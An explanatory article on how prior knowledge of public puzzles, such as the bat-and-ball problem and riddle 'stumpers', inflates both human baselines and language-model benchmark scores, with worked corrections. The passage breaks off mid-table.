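# Prior knowledge and contamination in benchmarks built from public puzzles

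## What it means to know a puzzle in advance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do. Many benchmarks take their tasks from riddles and puzzles that have long been on the web together with their solutions. For comparison, researchers often give the same puzzles to a sample of people, whose score is called the human baseline. This comparison assumes that both the people and the model work out the answers. In practice, some people already know an answer or look it up. The model's training text may have included the puzzle, or the model may find it with a search tool during the test. Each of these can raise a score without improving the ability to solve problems.

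Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which the score supports claims about the phenomenon. For a puzzle benchmark, the phenomenon is usually reasoning or insight, and Bean and colleagues state that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning".

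Human baselines are fairly common, but benchmark makers tend to describe them in little detail. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with people in 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports of 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and found a human baseline in 49, only one of which stated a time limit. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards full points only if the makers state the human score and explain how they obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, also requires a description of the resources participants could use, which matters because access to the web changes what a test measures.

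### The bat and the ball

The best-known puzzle in this literature concerns a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The solver has to find the price of the ball.

Most people answer 10 cents. Write x for the price of the ball, so that the bat costs x + 1.00. Then

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The tempting answer, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, describe the error as a misreading in which people split $1.10 into a dollar and 10 cents and overlook the words "more than". This amounts to solving 1.00 + x = 1.10.

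The psychologist Shane Frederick published the problem in 2005 as one of the three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), each of which has a tempting wrong answer. *Decoding Stumpers* (Goldstein, Havin and colleagues, 2023) studies a related kind of puzzle, the stumper, which it defines as a one-step riddle with a misleading cue that gives the solver a picture of the situation that blocks the solution. In one example, Alex is a blood relative of Bobbie and Bobbie is a blood relative of Charlie, yet Alex and Charlie are not blood relatives. The answer is that Alex and Charlie come from different sides of Bobbie's family; they could be Bobbie's parents. Participants in that study solved about 38% of the stumpers. *Learning psychology from riddles* (Bar-Hillel, Noah and Frederick, 2018) observes that most people fail to solve such riddles but find the answers obvious afterwards.

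One earlier meeting can spoil a puzzle of this type because all the difficulty sits in a single step and the answer fits into a few words. A solver who remembers the answer has nothing left to do, whereas someone who has seen a long division problem before still has to divide. *Retention of problem solutions* (2000) reports that students who had solved a problem themselves recalled the solution almost perfectly a week later, far better than students who had only seen the answer. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, a review, cites work in which people recalled riddles better when the solution had come with an "Aha!" experience. So the people most likely to carry an answer into the next study are often those who could have found it anyway, which complicates the arithmetic below.

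### Degrees of exposure

"Having seen the puzzle" covers several different states, and they do not have the same effect.

Seeing a question without its answer does little to help people solve it later. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, followed 14,053 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who took the test up to 25 times, usually without feedback. Scores rose by an average of 0.024 items per repetition, and workers missed 90% of the problems they had missed the time before. Raoelison and De Neys had 62 people solve 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in about an hour, each with a different story and numbers. Of these people, 38 were mostly wrong throughout, 14 were right from the first trial, and only 10 began solving it correctly along the way, all before the twentieth trial.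 Even telling people whether they were right seems to help few of them, according to *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*.

Having seen a puzzle with its answer is different from having seen only the question. In *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, Haigh (2016) gave the CRT to 142 online volunteers and then asked what they had seen before. Those who believed they had seen at least one correct answer scored 2.59 out of 3 on average. Those who had seen a problem but no answer scored 2.13, and the rest scored 1.48. This order is expected, but the sizes of the gaps are unreliable, because Meyer and colleagues found that good solvers are also better at remembering that they took the test. Having the answer also doesn't guarantee a correct response. In one experiment, Andrew Meyer and Frederick printed the solution under the problem and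 asked respondents to type it in. The forum post *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* relays the result, which was that 23% still got it wrong.

A solver may also know the type of trick a puzzle uses without having seen that puzzle before. The clearest evidence comes from *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021). The researchers first set aside 19 people who recognised the bat-and-ball problem and solved it. Of the remaining 104, 21.2% answered correctly. Everyone then read a short explanation of why 10 cents is wrong and 5 cents is right, and tried a new problem in which a banana and an apple cost $1.40 together and the banana costs a dollar more than the apple. This time 68.3% were right. The apple costs 20 cents, so they must have applied the method rather than repeated the earlier answer. In a later study with the same kind of training, the benefit lasted at least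 two months.

Boissin and colleagues interpret the result as improved intuition. Meyer is sceptical of such interpretations. He and Frederick distinguish between intuiting an answer and quickly applying a solution learned earlier, as CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* reports. For a benchmark, the dispute matters less than the fact that a participant can arrive with the solution to an item they have never seen. Goldstein and colleagues partly guarded against this by giving each person a single stumper, so that nobody could learn from one riddle how to approach the next.

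Knowing a puzzle's type can also mislead. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) pairs genuine riddles with near-copies that differ in one detail and need only a literal answer. Language models tended to treat the copies as trick questions, while people tended to take the genuine riddles literally.

### Routes

People can know an answer because they remember it or because they look it up during the test, whether on a website or by asking a chatbot or another person. According to *Upon Repeated Reflection*, Mechanical Turk workers can learn the answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) by participating repeatedly, talking to other participants or searching outside the platform. About half of Haigh's volunteers had seen at least one of the problems before, and they mostly reported seeing them in earlier studies, in popular media, or at school or university. Meyer and colleagues counted over 300 YouTube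 videos explaining the bat-and-ball problem as of 2018.

For models, the counterpart of memory is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's puzzles or answers, exact or reworded, in the training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list the usual ways this happens. Developers collect web text in bulk, which may include the benchmark's own files, as well as blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that keep a problem's structure but change its wording. Similar questions and answers can enter later, in the smaller sets of examples that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions, and some developers may add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard ranking. A model may not have stored a puzzle that was in its training data, so researchers have to test for that separately.

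Search-time contamination, the counterpart of look-up, occurs when a model finds the published answers with a search tool while taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that search and read the web over many steps, and separates three degrees of leakage. The search may return addresses that reveal only a benchmark's name or question numbers, the wording or source of the question without the answer, or both question and answer. The main system tested, Tongyi Deep Research, took medical exam questions. Where it had found the answer, it was right on 96% to 98% of questions in three of the benchmarks, but on 73% of the 22 such questions in the harder MedXpertQA.

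As with people, finding the question alone did not help the system much. On MedMCQA, another medical benchmark, the system answered 62% of questions correctly after finding the question without its answer, compared with 84% after finding only benchmark names or similar information. Hard questions probably lead to longer searches, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that finding the question reduced accuracy.

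### How much the score rises

Suppose that a share k of the answers in a test comes from solvers who know the puzzle in front of them. Let a be their accuracy, s the accuracy that they would have had on the same puzzles unaided, and n the accuracy of all the other answers. The test gives a score of ka + (1 − k)n. Without the knowledge it would have given ks + (1 − k)n. Subtracting the second expression from the first removes n altogether:

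inflation = k(a − s)

For a model, which is a single solver, k is the share of puzzles known in advance. s is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a person who knows a puzzle would have done without that knowledge. Inflation is small when few solvers know the puzzles or when those who do would have solved them anyway. It is negative if knowledge makes solvers do worse, for example by leading them to look for a trick that isn't there.

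In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each person answers one riddle. Twenty already know theirs, and 19 of the twenty answer correctly, so a is 0.95. Without that knowledge, 11 of the twenty would have answered correctly, so s is 0.55. Of the other 80 people, 28 answer correctly. The baseline is 47%, but it would have been 39% if nobody had known their riddle. The identity gives the same 8-point difference: 0.20 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.08. Dropping the twenty would leave 28 correct out of 80, or 35%, which is too low because the people who knew their riddle were also better than average at riddles.

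Now a model answers 100 riddles of the same difficulty. It knows 30 of them and gets 27 right, where unaided it would have solved 15. Of the other 70 it solves 28. Its score is 55%, its unaided score 43%, and its inflation 12 points. Suppose that researchers can correct either score exactly:

| Correction | People | Model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 47% | 55% | 8 points |
| People only | 39% | 55% | 16 points |
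| Model only | 47% | 43% | −4 points |
| Both sides | 39% | 43% | 4 points |

The model's uncorrected lead is 4 points too large because its score is inflated by 12 points and the people's by 8. Correcting only the human score removes the 8 points that were offsetting part of the model's inflation, so the error triples to 12. Correcting only the model's score wrongly puts the people ahead. When both scores are inflated, correcting only one makes the comparison worse unless that score's inflation is at least twice the other's. If both are inflated equally, the gap between them is right, though each score is too high.

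### Where knowledge belongs in the test

A vocabulary test measures whether someone remembers what words like "laconic" mean, and a trivia test likewise measures remembered facts. Unaided accuracy has little meaning on these tests, since a person without the knowledge can only guess. Prior exposure can still spoil them. A vocabulary test might use fifty words to estimate how many of several thousand a person knows, and someone who memorised those fifty from a leaked answer key may know hardly any of the others.

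A puzzle is meant to measure how a solver handles an unfamiliar problem, which it cannot do if the solver recalls the answer. Solvers still need some knowledge, however. For example, nobody can solve the riddle about Alex and Charlie without knowing how families work. When a benchmark requires background knowledge that it is not meant to measure, Bean and colleagues recommend testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores.

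Meyer and colleagues object to treating every learned answer as a fault. Someone who doubts their first answer to the bat-and-ball problem, searches for the solution, sits through a tutorial and remembers it has arguably shown the disposition the CRT was built to detect. Their data give this some support. Among 1,407 workers who took the test at least twice, the last score predicted results on the SAT, the American college admission test, about as well as the first. This is a good argument when the test is used to measure reflectiveness in people, but it is much weaker when people are compared with a model, because the model's stored answer came from its training data and is no sign of doubt or patience.

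## How published comparisons of people and models have handled it

In an early study, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) gave people and chatbots the same riddles and screened the people for prior knowledge. The riddles were all 76 "stumpers" from a compendium by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel. The researchers recruited 81 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies, and gave each person one stumper. Participants wrote an answer or typed "IDK" if they did not know. The researchers replaced anyone who reported knowing the riddle or finding its answer online. Two of the researchers judged the answers and excluded the one response on which they disagreed.

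People solved 38.15% of the stumpers, close to the 35% in Bar-Hillel's own data. The study also tested two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, Davinci-2 and Davinci-3, and two of its newer chat models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Each model answered the stumpers once with no examples and once after reading two other riddles with their answers. With no examples, GPT-4 solved about 58% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55%. With examples, both solved 51%. The GPT-3 models solved between 26% and 33%, so only the chat models did better than people. The scores without examples are the fairer comparison because no participant had a practice riddle.

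Replacing participants suits this design better than dropping them, because each stumper has only about one answer. Dropping a person would have removed the stumper too, and the best-known riddles would have been the most likely to go. Replacement still lowers the baseline a little, since people who know a riddle tend to be better solvers than those who replace them. The size of this effect depends on how many people were replaced, which Goldstein and colleagues do not report. The human score matches 29 correct answers out of 76, and five more people took part than there were stumpers. Those five may be the ones who were replaced, though this is a guess. If so, replacement lowered the baseline by at most about 4 percentage points, and by that much only if all five would have solved their riddles unaided.

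The researchers did not test whether the models had stored any of the stumpers, so they corrected only the human score.

### How much recall would close the gap

With so few answers, the human score is imprecise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from testing a limited sample, is

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 76) = 0.056, or 5.6 points.

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 49%, which excludes GPT-4's 58%. GPT-4's score has a similar margin of error if the 76 stumpers are treated as a sample from a larger set of such riddles. The 20-point gap then has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The 13-point gap that remains when GPT-4 sees examples could more easily be due to chance.

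Recall could explain the gap more easily. Let r be the share of stumpers that GPT-4 recalled. Suppose that it answered all of those correctly and solved the others at the human rate. Then

r + (1 − r) × 0.38 = 0.58, so r = 0.20 / 0.62 = 0.32.

This is about 24 of the 76 stumpers. At the human rate, GPT-4 would have solved about 20 of the other 52, for a total of 44, or 58%. Recalling only 21% of the stumpers would have been enough to produce the 51% it scored when given examples.

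Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-4 had stored that many. The set includes the old riddle, explained all over the web, about a surgeon who recognises an injured boy as "my son" although the boy's father has just died. Other stumpers in the set are probably much less well known. Without a test for stored riddles, the result is equally consistent with GPT-4 being better than people at stumpers and with it being no better but remembering a third of the answers.

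Another task in the study does not separate recall from reasoning. Goldstein and colleagues showed each stumper with one correct and one incorrect solution and asked which was correct. People who had solved their stumper always chose correctly, and people who had failed to solve it chose correctly 64% of the time. GPT-4 chose correctly only 39% of the time, even on stumpers it had solved. A model ought to recognise the answer whether it had stored it or worked it out, so the low score counts against both explanations. Guessing would give 50%, so the score may also reflect a problem with the format, such as a preference for whichever option comes first.

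### The reworded stumpers

Goldstein and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-Turbo write two new versions of each stumper, with different names and wording, and then approved or edited each one by hand. The chat models averaged 43.4% on these 152 stumpers, only 5 points (about one standard error) above the human score on the originals. The researchers give the chat models' average on the originals as 57.8% in their text, which makes the drop 14 points.

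That average does not match the paper's chart, which shows the four chat models scoring 55%, 58%, 51% and 51%. Their mean is about 54%, which makes the fall closer to 10 points. The equivalent average for the GPT-3 models does match the chart. The 57.8% figure may instead be GPT-4's score without examples, since 44 out of 76 is 57.9%.

A fall of either size could occur because the chat models had recalled some of the original riddles from their exact wording, or because the new versions were harder. A stumper depends on careful phrasing, and a small change can remove a clue or allow a second answer. The GPT-3 models' scores also fell, from 29.6% to 22.5%. That is a loss of about a quarter, and the chat models lost between a fifth and a quarter, which fits a general rise in difficulty. The researchers did not test the new versions on people and acknowledge that the set may differ from the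 original. The 43.4% may still include some recall, because changing the names leaves the trick intact and a model that has stored the solution may still apply it.

### Puzzle tests since 2025

*Reasoning or Memorization* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) included the missing control, a group of people who answered both the old and the new items. The items were *xiehouyu*, Chinese sayings in which the speaker gives a riddle-like first part and the listener supplies the rest, often through a pun. For example, "Confucius moving house" leads to "nothing but books", which in Chinese sounds the same as "nothing but losing". The researchers took 900 sayings from a dictionary, and linguistics students wrote 243 new ones, all based on puns. More than 100 native speakers chose the meaning of each saying from four options and rated its familiarity from 1 to 4. The models answered the same type of question.

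| Accuracy on sayings based on puns | Little-known, from the dictionary | New |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| Six leading Chinese models, average | 90.6% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% |

The Chinese models led people by 19 points on the little-known sayings but were 2 points behind on the new ones. People scored only about 3 points lower on the new sayings, so difficulty probably explains little of the models' 24-point fall, which Hu and colleagues attribute to memorisation. In support of this, the Chinese models produced 40% more text when answering the new sayings than the little-known ones, while the American models produced only 2% more. Gemini's lead over people did not shrink at all, so contamination can explain one model's lead without explaining another's.

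Hu and colleagues used the familiarity ratings to sort the sayings, but did not remove the answers of individuals who knew them. A saying with an average rating below 2.5 counted as little-known even if one of its five or more raters knew it well, so the human score of 71.5% may include some recall. People were right 99.0% of the time on the 12 pun-based sayings with higher ratings. Most of the new sayings also reuse the pun of an existing one, which could help both people and models. The researchers excluded participants who failed simple attention checks, but they do not report a rule against looking up answers.

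van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, avoided published puzzles by making their own. Each puzzle gives three clues to one Dutch word. The answer *advocaat*, for instance, fits clues describing a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog, and a lawyer. Nine native speakers volunteered. Seven of them divided the 200 test puzzles among themselves and solved 51.5%, while the other two each attempted all 200 and solved 49.5% and 61.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, working without web access, solved 88.8%.

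The main text does not say whether the volunteers were asked if they already knew the puzzles, or whether they were allowed to look things up. Familiarity matters less here because the puzzles were new, but look-up could matter more. The clues came from Dutch Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different things a word can refer to, so anyone who searched for the clues might have found the source page.

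Models may have seen the Wikipedia pages behind the clues during training. van Noord and Voors argue that this exposure is not enough to solve the puzzles, because every model with downloadable weights that they tested scored below 40%. That holds for those models, but it is little evidence of how much a stronger model gained from the same pages. In a more informative check, they gave a keyword-matching program the clues and the Wikipedia descriptions for 2,087 candidate words, and it ranked the right word first for 69.0% of the puzzles. The clues are therefore still close to their source even after rewriting, and a model that remembered the pages well could solve many puzzles by matching.

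Every solver needs background knowledge, such as knowing that advocaat is a drink. But a solver who remembers that a single page lists the drink, the lawyer and the coach can skip the hard part of the puzzle, which is searching for a word that connects them.

Other puzzle tests still use public material. *Puzzled by Puzzles* (2025) took its rebuses, pictures that stand for a word or phrase, from an online collection. Non-experts solved between 22% and 45% of them. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, solved 55%, which was better than the non-experts but below the expert score of 81%. Part of an expert's advantage on public rebuses could come from having seen them before. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) also draws on a public forum, but uses posting dates to set aside puzzles that appeared after most of the tested models' training data ended. For *The Riddle Riddle*, participants answered on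 paper in a quiet room on campus. The researchers dropped 8 of 600 trials because participants were already familiar with the riddle, and tested whether the models could complete the riddles from memory.

### Small samples and missing details

SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions, keeps its questions private. This makes prior exposure unlikely for both people and models, although a participant could still paste a question into a chatbot. The weakness is the small human sample. In *Simple Bench*, an early web page for the project, Philip wrote that English speakers could score 90% or more. The measured average was 83.7%, from what SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* calls "our small sample of nine participants". *SimpleBench*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes that baseline as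 provisional and says the test has 213 questions with six options each.

According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software vendor's notes on the test, each of the nine people answered 25 random questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question, as in the stumper study. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, but it is probably larger because nine people can differ a good deal. SimpleBench at one stage reported that people outperformed every model, when the best model had scored 81.9%. By September 2026 Tabbit listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%. The best model thus went from about 2 points below the human baseline to 3 points above it, but nine people are too few to establish either difference.

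SimpleBench at least states how many people took part, whereas 28 of the 49 reports with a human baseline in *HumanVQA*'s audit of image benchmarks did not. The audit recorded sample sizes, scores and viewing conditions such as screen size, but nothing about prior exposure or looking up answers, so it cannot show how common screening is. *HumanVQA* also cautions that a study with a thin report may still have been careful.

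Their own experiment shows how much an unreported detail can matter. Participants answered questions about 960 images under several conditions. They scored 81.0% when they read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked, but 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 6 beat the higher human score and 13 beat the lower one. A reader told only that "people scored 67%" would not know that seven of those 13 models did not beat people who had unlimited viewing time.

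### What the checklists ask for

Reporting standards could close some of these gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires AI developers who use a human baseline to state the number of participants, their qualifications, the resources available to them and the time they were allowed. For full credit, developers must also describe recruitment, incentives, the time participants actually spent and any sign that they ignored the instructions. Developers would therefore report permitted look-up under resources and forbidden look-up under failures to follow instructions. *STREAM* does not ask whether participants had seen the questions before. Neither does the protocol recommended in *HumanVQA*, which asks researchers to give people and models the same items, answer options and scoring, and to report details such as timing and the number of participants per item.

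The omission matters less for the tests these standards address than it would for public riddles. A chemistry exam for experts largely tests what they already know, and few people will have seen a particular question about a particular photograph.

Developers do not always follow such standards, either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with STREAM. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

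A checklist for puzzles would need to add only counts of how many participants already knew an item and how many looked one up. Goldstein and colleagues asked participants about both and acted on the answers, but published neither count.

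## Asking participants whether they have seen the puzzle

Goldstein and colleagues replaced participants who said they knew the riddle. This gives a fair human baseline only if people report their prior exposure accurately and those who knew the riddle would otherwise have done no better on it than their replacements. Most of the evidence on both points comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), because psychologists began to doubt its scores after giving its three problems to the same online participants many times.

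At least three other research groups have asked participants the same question as Haigh. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, surveyed 2,272 German-speaking adults, whom research assistants recruited through friends and relatives, and analysed the 2,137 who answered all the relevant questions. Bialek and Pennycook (2017), in *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*, pooled six studies of undergraduates and Mechanical Turk workers. Meyer and colleagues asked thousands of workers how many of the three problems they had seen.

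| | People | Reported prior exposure | Average score out of 3, exposed | Average score out of 3, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haigh | 142 | 51.4% | 2.36 | 1.48 |
| Stieger and Reips | 2,137 | 44.9% | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| Bialek and Pennycook | 2,494 | about a third | 1.65 | 1.02 |
| Meyer and colleagues, first appearance | 5,106 | 54.2% | 1.62 | 1.02 |

In every survey, people who reported having seen the test did better. The smallest gap, in Stieger and Reips's data, is 0.41 standard deviations. These gaps may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. Stieger and Reips's experienced participants were younger, with an average age of 35 against 43 for the others, and better educated. Someone who reads popular psychology or volunteers for many studies is more likely to have seen the bat-and-ball problem, and may also be better at such problems.

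### Bounds on the human score

Haigh found that people who had seen the bat-and-ball problem before were much more likely to solve it. Of the 61 who had seen it, 45 solved it (73.8%), compared with 33 of the 81 who had not (40.7%). Overall, 78 of the 142 participants solved it (54.9%).

A baseline should estimate what all 142 would have scored if none of them had ever seen the problem. The 81 would still have produced 33 correct answers. Let x be the number of the 61 who would have solved it unaided. Then

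unaided score = (33 + x) / 142

Nobody can observe x, but two assumptions limit its range. If exposure did not reduce the number of correct answers, x is at most 45 and the score is at most 54.9%. If the 61 would have done at least as well without exposure as the 81 did, the score is at least 40.7%.

The upper bound is the score with everyone included, and the lower bound is the score without those who had seen the problem. Excluding them is therefore right only if they would have done exactly as well unaided as the others did. In this sample, excluding them comes closer to the truth if fewer than 35 of the 61 would have solved the problem unaided. Otherwise, including everyone comes closer.

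Both assumptions are plausible, but the bounds are much wider without them. The score would be 23.2% if all 61 had failed unaided and 66.2% if all 61 had succeeded. The bounds also assume that the participants' reports are accurate, and they don't account for sampling error. With only 81 people, the 95% confidence interval around 40.7% runs from about 30% to 51%.

A range of 14 points can decide whether a model beats people. A model that solved 50% of puzzles like this one would score higher than people if the researchers had dropped the exposed participants, but lower if they had kept them in.

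### How much of the gap is ability

Meyer and colleagues had tested many of the same workers before, so they could check the workers' reports against records from those earlier tests. They collected 8,017 responses from workers who had definitely seen all three problems. In 6,649 of these (83%), the worker reported seeing all three, and in 616 (8%), the worker reported seeing none.

The workers who reported seeing none of the three problems averaged 1.10 correct answers, and those who reported seeing all three averaged 1.97. The 0.87 gap is close to the 0.88 in Haigh's survey, although here both groups had seen the problems. Those who remembered had probably taken the test more often, but extra attempts added very little. The gap probably exists mainly because better solvers remember the test better. Across all the workers, the estimated gain from exposure to the whole test was 0.829 items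 based on self-reports, while the actual gain was 0.024 per exposure.

Strict exclusion would have worked badly with these data, because all the workers who reported no exposure had in fact seen the test. Keeping only their responses would have lowered the average from 1.86 to 1.10, or from 62% to 37% correct.

This suggests that the true figure in Haigh's survey is nearer the upper bound, but probably not at it. Meyer and colleagues' workers usually saw the problems without feedback, whereas 34 of Haigh's 73 exposed volunteers believed they had seen a correct answer, and information about the answers raises scores more than seeing the problems alone. In an earlier series of surveys, Meyer and colleagues told workers that the three tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Among the 1,298 who later returned, the average score rose from 1.67 to 1.93 on the second try and was 2.07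 when they next took the test. The total gain of 0.40 items is about 17 times the gain from an ordinary repetition.

*Upon Repeated Reflection* summarises Meyer and colleagues as finding that, without feedback, only workers who remembered the problems improved substantially. But Meyer and colleagues attribute the gains to workers who kept spending time on the problems. They reasoned that improvement should depend on the number of weeks between attempts if workers were picking up the answers in daily life, and on the minutes spent on later attempts if they were working the problems out. Minutes explained 4.7% of the variation in improvement and weeks 0.3%. This favours the explanation that workers were working the problems out, although most of the variation remains unexplained.

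### Good rankings and bad averages

Haigh concluded that prior exposure may have widely invalidated the CRT. Several later studies contradict this, and they are probably right about what they examined, the test's predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts other things about the same person.

Bialek and Pennycook compared 23 correlations between CRT scores and measures such as numeracy, religious belief and susceptibility to common reasoning errors. Only three differed significantly between people with and without prior exposure, and all three were stronger among the exposed. Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand (2018), in *Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time*, found 3,302 Mechanical Turk workers who had taken the test at least twice, with a median of 221 days between the first and last attempts. The workers' first and last scores correlated at 0.81 and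 predicted belief in God about equally well, with correlations of −0.21 and −0.22. Meyer and colleagues found the same stability with college admission scores.

None of this makes the average score a sound human baseline. A correlation depends on who scores higher than whom and by how much, so it stays the same when everybody gains the same amount. If X is the score, Y another measure and c a constant, then

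corr(X + c, Y) = corr(X, Y), but mean(X + c) = mean(X) + c

Suppose four people take a test of ten riddles and solve 2, 4, 5 and 7. Then someone leaks the answers to two riddles that none of them had solved, and their scores rise to 4, 6, 7 and 9. The scores still predict other things about these people as well as before, because everyone gained two points, but the average has risen from 45% to 65%. A model that solved 55% would have beaten the human average before the leak but not after it.

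The effect was milder in Stagnaro and colleagues' data. Their table of first and last scores implies that the average rose from 1.33 to 1.54 out of three (44% to 51% correct), though the ranking hardly changed. About 26% of the workers improved and 10% got worse. Each exposure added 0.14 correct answers, six times the estimate from Meyer and colleagues. One likely reason is that Stagnaro and colleagues used studies from 2012 to 2017, while the lower estimate comes from a series that lasted about four months. Over a longer period, workers have more chances to take the test elsewhere or come across the answers.

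Bialek and Pennycook offer two explanations for why prior exposure doesn't make the test less valid. Perhaps only reflective people learn from seeing the problems again, because the others still think the problems are easy. Or perhaps capable people take part in more studies and learn nothing from the exposure. If the first explanation is right, including exposed people makes the baseline average too high, but if the second is right, their scores are accurate and removing them makes the average too low. The correlations fit both explanations, and Bialek and Pennycook acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between them.

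They also warn that exposure can distort a comparison of two groups' average scores if one group contains more experienced participants. The same distortion can affect a comparison between people and a model.

### Dropping people or dropping answers

Haigh says the most conservative method is to drop everyone who has seen any of the problems, and recommends it particularly when few people are affected. The score then changes little, because it can shift by no more than the share of answers removed. *The Riddle Riddle* dropped 8 of 600 trials, which moved its overall human score by at most 1.3 percentage points. In Haigh's survey, exclusion removed half the sample and reduced the average from 1.93 to 1.48, or from 64% to 49%.

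The exact exclusion rule also affects the score. Boissin and colleagues set aside people who both recognised the bat-and-ball problem and solved it. That suits a study of training, which needs participants who cannot yet solve the problem. It would be a mistake for a baseline, because it removes only people who solved the problem, which lowers the score. Applied to Haigh's figures, the rule would remove the 45 exposed people who were right and keep the 16 who were wrong. The score would then be 33 out of 97, or 34.0%, which is below even the lower bound.

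Researchers can instead keep the person and drop only the answers to puzzles that the person already knew. Pissani, Scholman and Demberg (2026) did this in *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning*, a study of how people understand metaphors that used an updated CRT as one of several measures of individual differences. The test had six trick questions and four ordinary ones to stop participants from expecting a trick every time. Participants indicated whether they had seen each question before, and anyone who had seen one or two of the trick questions was scored on the rest. The researchers had also publicly preregistered a plan to exclude from the CRT analysis anyone who had seen three or more, because they considered three questions too few for a reliable score, but no participant had seen that many.

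Fixing the limit beforehand stops researchers from choosing the rule that gives the result they prefer. However, scoring people on different questions causes a problem when the questions vary in difficulty. Among Haigh's volunteers who had not seen a given problem, 40.7% solved the bat and the ball, 53.7% the second problem and 63.3% the third. Someone of average ability would therefore be expected to score 52.6% across the three. If that person had seen the bat and the ball and researchers scored only the other two, the expected score would be 58.5%. Because the best-known problem was also the hardest, this method would make people who had seen it look better than they are.

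The remedy is to calculate the accuracy on each puzzle using only people who had not seen it, then average across puzzles. For Haigh's data this gives 52.6%, about 3 points more than dropping everyone who had seen any of the puzzles. This method uses more of the data, because someone who knows one puzzle still counts on the others, but it assumes that knowing one trick question doesn't make people warier of the next. Haigh suspected that it does but could not test this, because most of his volunteers had seen either all three problems or none.

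A third option is to drop familiar puzzles for everyone, including the model. Participants and the model then still answer the same questions, but the test shifts towards obscure puzzles, and a famous test may lose all its items. Each of the three CRT problems was familiar to at least a third of Haigh's volunteers.

### Replacing people

Replacing participants who have seen a puzzle keeps every puzzle in the test, but if the replacements come from the same pool, it biases the baseline as much as dropping those participants does.

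The number of recruits needed to find newcomers also depends on the pool. Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Online panels in social science research*, compared Mechanical Turk with Prime Panels, a service that combines several market-research panels. On Mechanical Turk, 78.7% of participants had seen the CRT before, compared with 19.1% on Prime Panels. To find 80 people who had not seen it, a researcher would need about 376 recruits from Mechanical Turk or 99 from Prime Panels. The 99 includes only people who passed a short check of attention and English. About a third of Prime Panels participants failed that check, so the researcher would need closer to 145 recruits.

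Many of these workers have also seen tasks other than the CRT. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* cites a study of 300 of them in which more than half had already encountered the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, two standard experiments in economics.

Participants from a pool with less exposure to the puzzles may also differ in other ways. Mechanical Turk workers solved 1.18 more CRT problems than the Prime Panels participants who passed the check, but they were also nine years younger on average and more likely to have a degree. *Upon Repeated Reflection* reports that 43.5% of Mechanical Turk workers solved the bat-and-ball problem in 2016, compared with 11.7% of another commercial panel in 2018. A researcher could get a human baseline almost four times as high by choosing the first pool over the second. Exposure probably explains part of that difference,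 but nobody can tell how much from the two scores alone.

### Adjusting the score statistically

When too many participants have seen the puzzle to exclude them, Haigh suggests keeping everyone and controlling for exposure statistically. Bialek and Pennycook likewise suggest planning to include exposure as a covariate, a variable whose influence the analysis tries to remove. This is sensible for psychologists comparing two groups of people, but it achieves less for a human baseline than it seems to. A statistical model with exposure as its only variable predicts that an unexposed person will score the average of the unexposed group. For the bat-and-ball puzzle that average is 40.7%, the same result as dropping the exposed people.

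A better adjustment needs a variable that predicts skill at puzzles. Stieger and Reips report scores by level of education, so education can serve as that variable in a simple version. Among people with a university degree, for example, the average score was 1.99 for those with experience of such tasks and 1.55 for those without. The adjustment gives each experienced person the average score of inexperienced people with the same level of education, as an estimate of how they would have scored without that experience.

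| Method | Average score out of 3 |
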